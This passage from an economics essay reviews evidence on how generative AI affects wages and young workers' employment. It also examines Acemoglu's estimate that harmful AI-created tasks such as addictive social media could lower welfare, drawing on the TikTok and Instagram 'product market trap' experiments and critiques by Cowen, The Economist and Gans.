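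The narrowing pay gap agrees in direction with Acemoglu's table, where people with bachelor's degrees gain less than high school graduates. But the gap is narrowing through slower growth in graduates' pay, which is not what optimists expected. The link to AI is also only a correlation. A shortage of workers after the pandemic had already raised low-skill wages, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* reports that this could reverse a third of the previous four decades' increase in wage inequality within three years.

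Pay has also lagged in exposed occupations more generally. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure. Wages were 4.9% lower and starting wages 10.8% lower in the more exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Because better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, such losses would narrow the pay gaps between occupations.

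*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) similarly reports that exposure to AI raises the pay of workers with little education and holds down pay at the top, as more people become able to do work that once required high skill.

The gap between younger and older workers seems to be widening, mainly in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and found no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable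 gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they use it to assist with work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Several findings weaken the case that AI caused the whole decline. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18% to 9% when the researchers account for education, although education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared. But the gap kept widening after these occupations had returned to their earlier position, so the end of the boom cannot explain all of it. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a national survey,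 which is small enough to be chance.

The two US studies disagree about pay. Azar and colleagues find lower wages, including a large fall in young workers' starting pay, but no change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young workers but little difference in base pay, and no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting pay. Their payroll records measure what firms pay more directly, but exclude bonuses and overtime and overrepresent large firms. A pay penalty is therefore less certain than the slowdown in hiring young workers.

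Experience may explain why AI helps some workers and hurts others in equally exposed occupations. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, published by the Dallas Fed, Davis (2026) examined the pay premium that experienced workers earn over beginners. Where that premium is very small, exposure to AI is associated with slower wage growth. Where it is large, exposure is associated with wage growth that is 0.2 percentage points higher. Davis argues that AI can replace knowledge learned from books but complements knowledge gained on the job.

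In Denmark, by contrast, studies had found effects on workers of less than 1% as of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' September 2025 review.

The US evidence fits Acemoglu's view that AI would not produce large, general gains for lower-paid workers within a few years. It also reveals a gap in his analysis, which divides workers into 500 groups partly by age but reports results only by education, gender, ethnicity and birthplace. His model also has no unemployment, so it cannot represent young people who fail to get a first job.

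## Harmful new tasks and the difference between GDP and welfare

GDP counts what people pay for, whether or not it makes them better off. In Acemoglu's analysis, harmful new tasks and added investment can each make GDP rise more than welfare.

### How a new task can lower welfare

Acemoglu defines welfare W as consumption C minus harm E:

W = C − E

E covers damage that prices leave out, such as the effects of misinformation. When AI creates a new task, so that the number of tasks N grows, welfare changes by the output the task adds minus the harm it does:

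dW/dN = dY/dN − dE/dN

A task that adds $100 of output and does $40 of harm raises welfare by $60. If it does $136 of harm, welfare falls by $36, but GDP still rises by $100. Acemoglu's examples of bad tasks are deepfakes, misleading digital advertisements, addictive social media and cyberattacks that use AI. He had no measurements of the harm these do per dollar, so he used one from an experiment on social media.

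### The social media experiment

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to value three situations, each lasting four weeks:

- **Leaving alone:** how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account while everyone else stayed.
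- **Leaving a smaller network:** how much they would need if the researchers also asked all other participants at their university to deactivate.
- **No platform:** whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves.

Real money depended on the answers, which gave students a reason to be honest. The researchers told them that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

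In a December 2025 article in the *American Economic Review*, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while everyone else stayed and $39 to quit if the network were smaller, but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. For Instagram, the figures were $47, $37 and $6.

These answers are consistent if being left out is worse for students than using TikTok. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. Using TikTok is then worth −$24, and being the only one without it must be worth −$79, which is $55 less. The student keeps using TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79. The usual measure of consumer benefit counts only the $55 difference, so it makes TikTok look valuable to people who would rather it did not exist.

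Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these users for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The researchers also studied map apps, which create little social pressure. Students highly valued the existence of those apps, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the results.

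The evidence that a trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact cost. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and they may differ from those who declined. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to remove the platform. But when the question was hypothetical, more Instagram users (57%) than TikTok users (33%) preferred a world without the platform. The true cost could also be higher than the estimates, because some users would have stayed even during a mass deactivation.

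### From $19 a month to 0.72% of GDP

Acemoglu used a 2023 draft of the study, which had slightly different numbers. Users valued their own access to TikTok at $59 a month and to Instagram at $47, an average of $53. They would have paid $28 to have everyone off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram, an average of $19. He assumes that platforms can turn the whole $53 into revenue, so each dollar of revenue comes with a net welfare loss of 19/53, or $0.36. In his formula, a dollar of output causes $1.36 of harm.

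He then adds up the industries in which AI might create such tasks:

- Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X had revenues of $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP.
- Spending on IT security was at least $78 billion, or 0.28%.
- Attackers spent at least a third as much as defenders, by assumption, which adds about 0.09%.

The total is 2% of GDP, and 0.02 × 0.36 gives a welfare loss of 0.72%. The journal article misprints this result as 0.072% in the section that explains the calculation, but has the correct figure in the introduction and conclusion.

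Acemoglu calls the exercise "extremely preliminary", and several of its inputs are doubtful. He divides revenue by US GDP, but the Meta and Alphabet revenues are worldwide totals, and only the TikTok figure is for the US alone. If half of the other companies' revenue came from abroad, the 2% figure would fall to about 1.2%.

Alphabet also accounts for two-thirds of the $460 billion, and most of its revenue comes from Google's search engine and other products that the experiment did not test. A search engine is more like a map app than TikTok, since people rarely use a search engine for fear of being left out. Acemoglu accepts that only a fraction of advertising revenue comes from manipulation, particularly in search. IT security is a different case, because customers buy it to protect themselves from criminals.

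The largest problem is that the 2% measures the current size of these industries, and most of that revenue came from businesses built before ChatGPT. To add 2% of GDP, AI would have to create harmful activity equal to all of that revenue within ten years.

Other choices make the estimate too low. Acemoglu leaves out students who did not use the platforms, although they would have paid even more to remove them. If platforms collect less than $53 per user, the harm per dollar of revenue is also greater. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of his calculation:

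| Change to the calculation | Harmful activity, share of GDP | Welfare loss, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.72% |
| Published results of the experiment | 2.0% | 0.59% |
| Non-users included | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Platforms collect half of the $53 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Half of revenue abroad, except TikTok's | 1.2% | 0.44% |
| Social media companies only | 0.55% | 0.20% |
| AI adds a quarter of the industries' present size | 0.5% | 0.18% |

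The loss could therefore be a quarter of Acemoglu's figure or twice as large. It depends most on how much AI causes these activities to grow, which he does not estimate.

### Investment and consumption

Even without harmful tasks, consumers gain less than the 1.56% rise in GDP in the fuller version of Acemoglu's model. Consumption grows by the TFP gain divided by one minus the capital share, or 0.66% / 0.57, which is only 1.16%. His simple model treats all capital income as the cost of equipment, so an economy with an output of 100 would change as follows:

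| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 101.56 | +1.56 |
| Equipment | 43 | 43.90 | +0.90 |
| Consumption | 57 | 57.66 | +0.66 |

More than half of the added output goes into equipment. Firms in a competitive market buy machines until the last one produces only as much as it costs, so the additional machines bring consumers no further gain.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objected to this reasoning in a 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that welfare is the total benefit to consumers and producers, which TFP does not fully measure, and that the cost of added investment does not cancel the gains from an innovation.

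Acemoglu's formula does not eliminate the gains either, since consumption still rises by 1.16%. Cowen was responding to a sentence in the draft that described TFP as the relevant measure of consumer welfare. The journal version is clearer that investment beyond a certain point adds to GDP without adding to welfare. Cowen's broader criticism is stronger, because the model has only one final good and so cannot show how much people gain from a product that did not exist before.

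Acemoglu does not combine the harm from bad tasks with his main estimate. If both effects occurred, measured GDP would rise by about 3.2%, with 1.16% from cheaper production and 2% from the harmful tasks. Consumers would be only 0.44% better off, because the 0.72% loss from those tasks would offset most of the 1.16% gain in consumption.

Even 0.44% is too high, because it comes from subtracting a percentage of GDP from a percentage of consumption. As the table shows, a 1.16% rise in consumption is worth 0.66% of GDP in his model, so a loss of 0.72% of GDP would cancel the whole gain. With the experiment's published results, a gain of 0.07% of GDP would remain.

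### Whether new tasks will mostly do harm

Acemoglu estimates the effect of harmful new tasks but not of beneficial ones, although he writes that beneficial tasks could add more than all the savings on existing work. One of his examples is an AI tool that helps an electrician find a fault in the power grid. He leaves such tasks out because data are lacking, the industry has other priorities, and the tasks may require new institutions and regulations.

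Cowen considers the omission a fatal flaw. A new good effectively had an infinite price before it existed, so its benefits can far exceed those of making an existing good cheaper. He finds no evidence in the paper that most new AI goods will do harm, and he doubts that they resemble social media. He argues that people use the image generator Midjourney because they enjoy it, not because their friends' use forces them to.

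Cowen's new goods differ somewhat from Acemoglu's new tasks. A chatbot that entertains people can raise welfare without creating work for anyone, so it may have no effect on wages. The benefits of new goods and new tasks both count toward welfare, however.

In Acemoglu's formula, each dollar of output from harmless new tasks adds a dollar of welfare, while each dollar from harmful ones subtracts 36 cents. New tasks would therefore lower welfare overall only if harmful ones made up more than about 74% of the new output. He does not estimate that share, so the 0.72% is better read as the welfare loss in one possible outcome than as a forecast.

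Free AI tools also bring benefits that GDP misses. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of GDP, beyond what they paid for it. But they asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up their own access, and TikTok looked valuable on the same kind of question. To rule out a trap, researchers would also need to ask what users would pay for nobody to have the tools. Social pressure is probably weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, though students and workers may feel they have to use AI because their competitors do.

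Cowen's main example of a valuable new good was Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial companions. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A popular AI product can therefore be accused of severe harm that its revenue does not reflect. One case is not enough to tell whether such products do more harm than good on average, and bankruptcy is a poor measure of harm or benefit.

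### Whether AI can be steered toward better tasks

Acemoglu's decision to leave out good tasks depends heavily on his view of where the industry is heading. He still held that view in 2026, arguing that the largest AI companies have a business model that extracts data and attention at scale (Fortune, 2026).

He explained why in a July essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Large technology companies already earn their money from software and advertising, and their dominance makes it hard for newcomers to try something else. Their leaders also pursue machines that outperform people and tend to underrate human skills. Acemoglu wants governments to tax labor and capital equally, subsidize demonstration projects, create a market for high-quality data, and tax digital advertising, which makes up most of his 2%.

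The essay also gives a reason to expect good tasks to arrive slowly. In 1997, the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was about 95% accurate, and Acemoglu began using it after injuring his arms. A company that soon went bankrupt bought its developer in 2000, and a later owner shifted its focus to medical and business customers. Acemoglu says consumers gained little over the next two decades, even though the underlying technology improved. This is only one product, but it shows that a technical advance can fail to produce useful applications within ten years.

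Acemoglu admits in the essay that AI models have improved much faster than he expected. He has also conceded that he missed "agentic AI", software that carries out multi-step work by itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. These concessions weaken his productivity forecast more than his argument about harm, because more capable AI could expand both good and bad tasks.

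In August, The Economist published a critique of Acemoglu headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), it attacked his approach to AI as pessimistic and unspecific. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reported that Acemoglu replied in a letter calling the article hostile, weak and in bad faith. Jacobin defends his aim of directing technology toward shared prosperity but agrees that his proposals are too vague.

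The vagueness matters for Acemoglu's estimate because nobody can count good tasks without a clear way to recognize them. In his essay, he recommends a tool that predicts where students will struggle, so that teachers can help them. But a school could use similar software to employ fewer teachers. Whether the tool creates a good task depends on the school as well as the developer, so the industry's priorities alone don't determine how many good tasks will appear.

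Acemoglu and the economist Joshua Gans argued on Twitter over who should decide AI's direction. Gans collected the exchange in October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu wants democratic institutions to decide and, in Gans's summary, would confine AI systems to safe uses. Gans answers that such limits would block discovery and leave experiments to a few organizations. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with harmful behavior by people.

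Gans's argument is good where useful applications are hard to predict, which is true of most new goods. His approach works less well for a product market trap. By the time the harm is visible, each user has a strong reason to stay, and nobody can escape by leaving on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues favor restrictions on design features that increase the fear of missing out. Such rules would target the cause of the trap without deciding in advance what people may use AI for.
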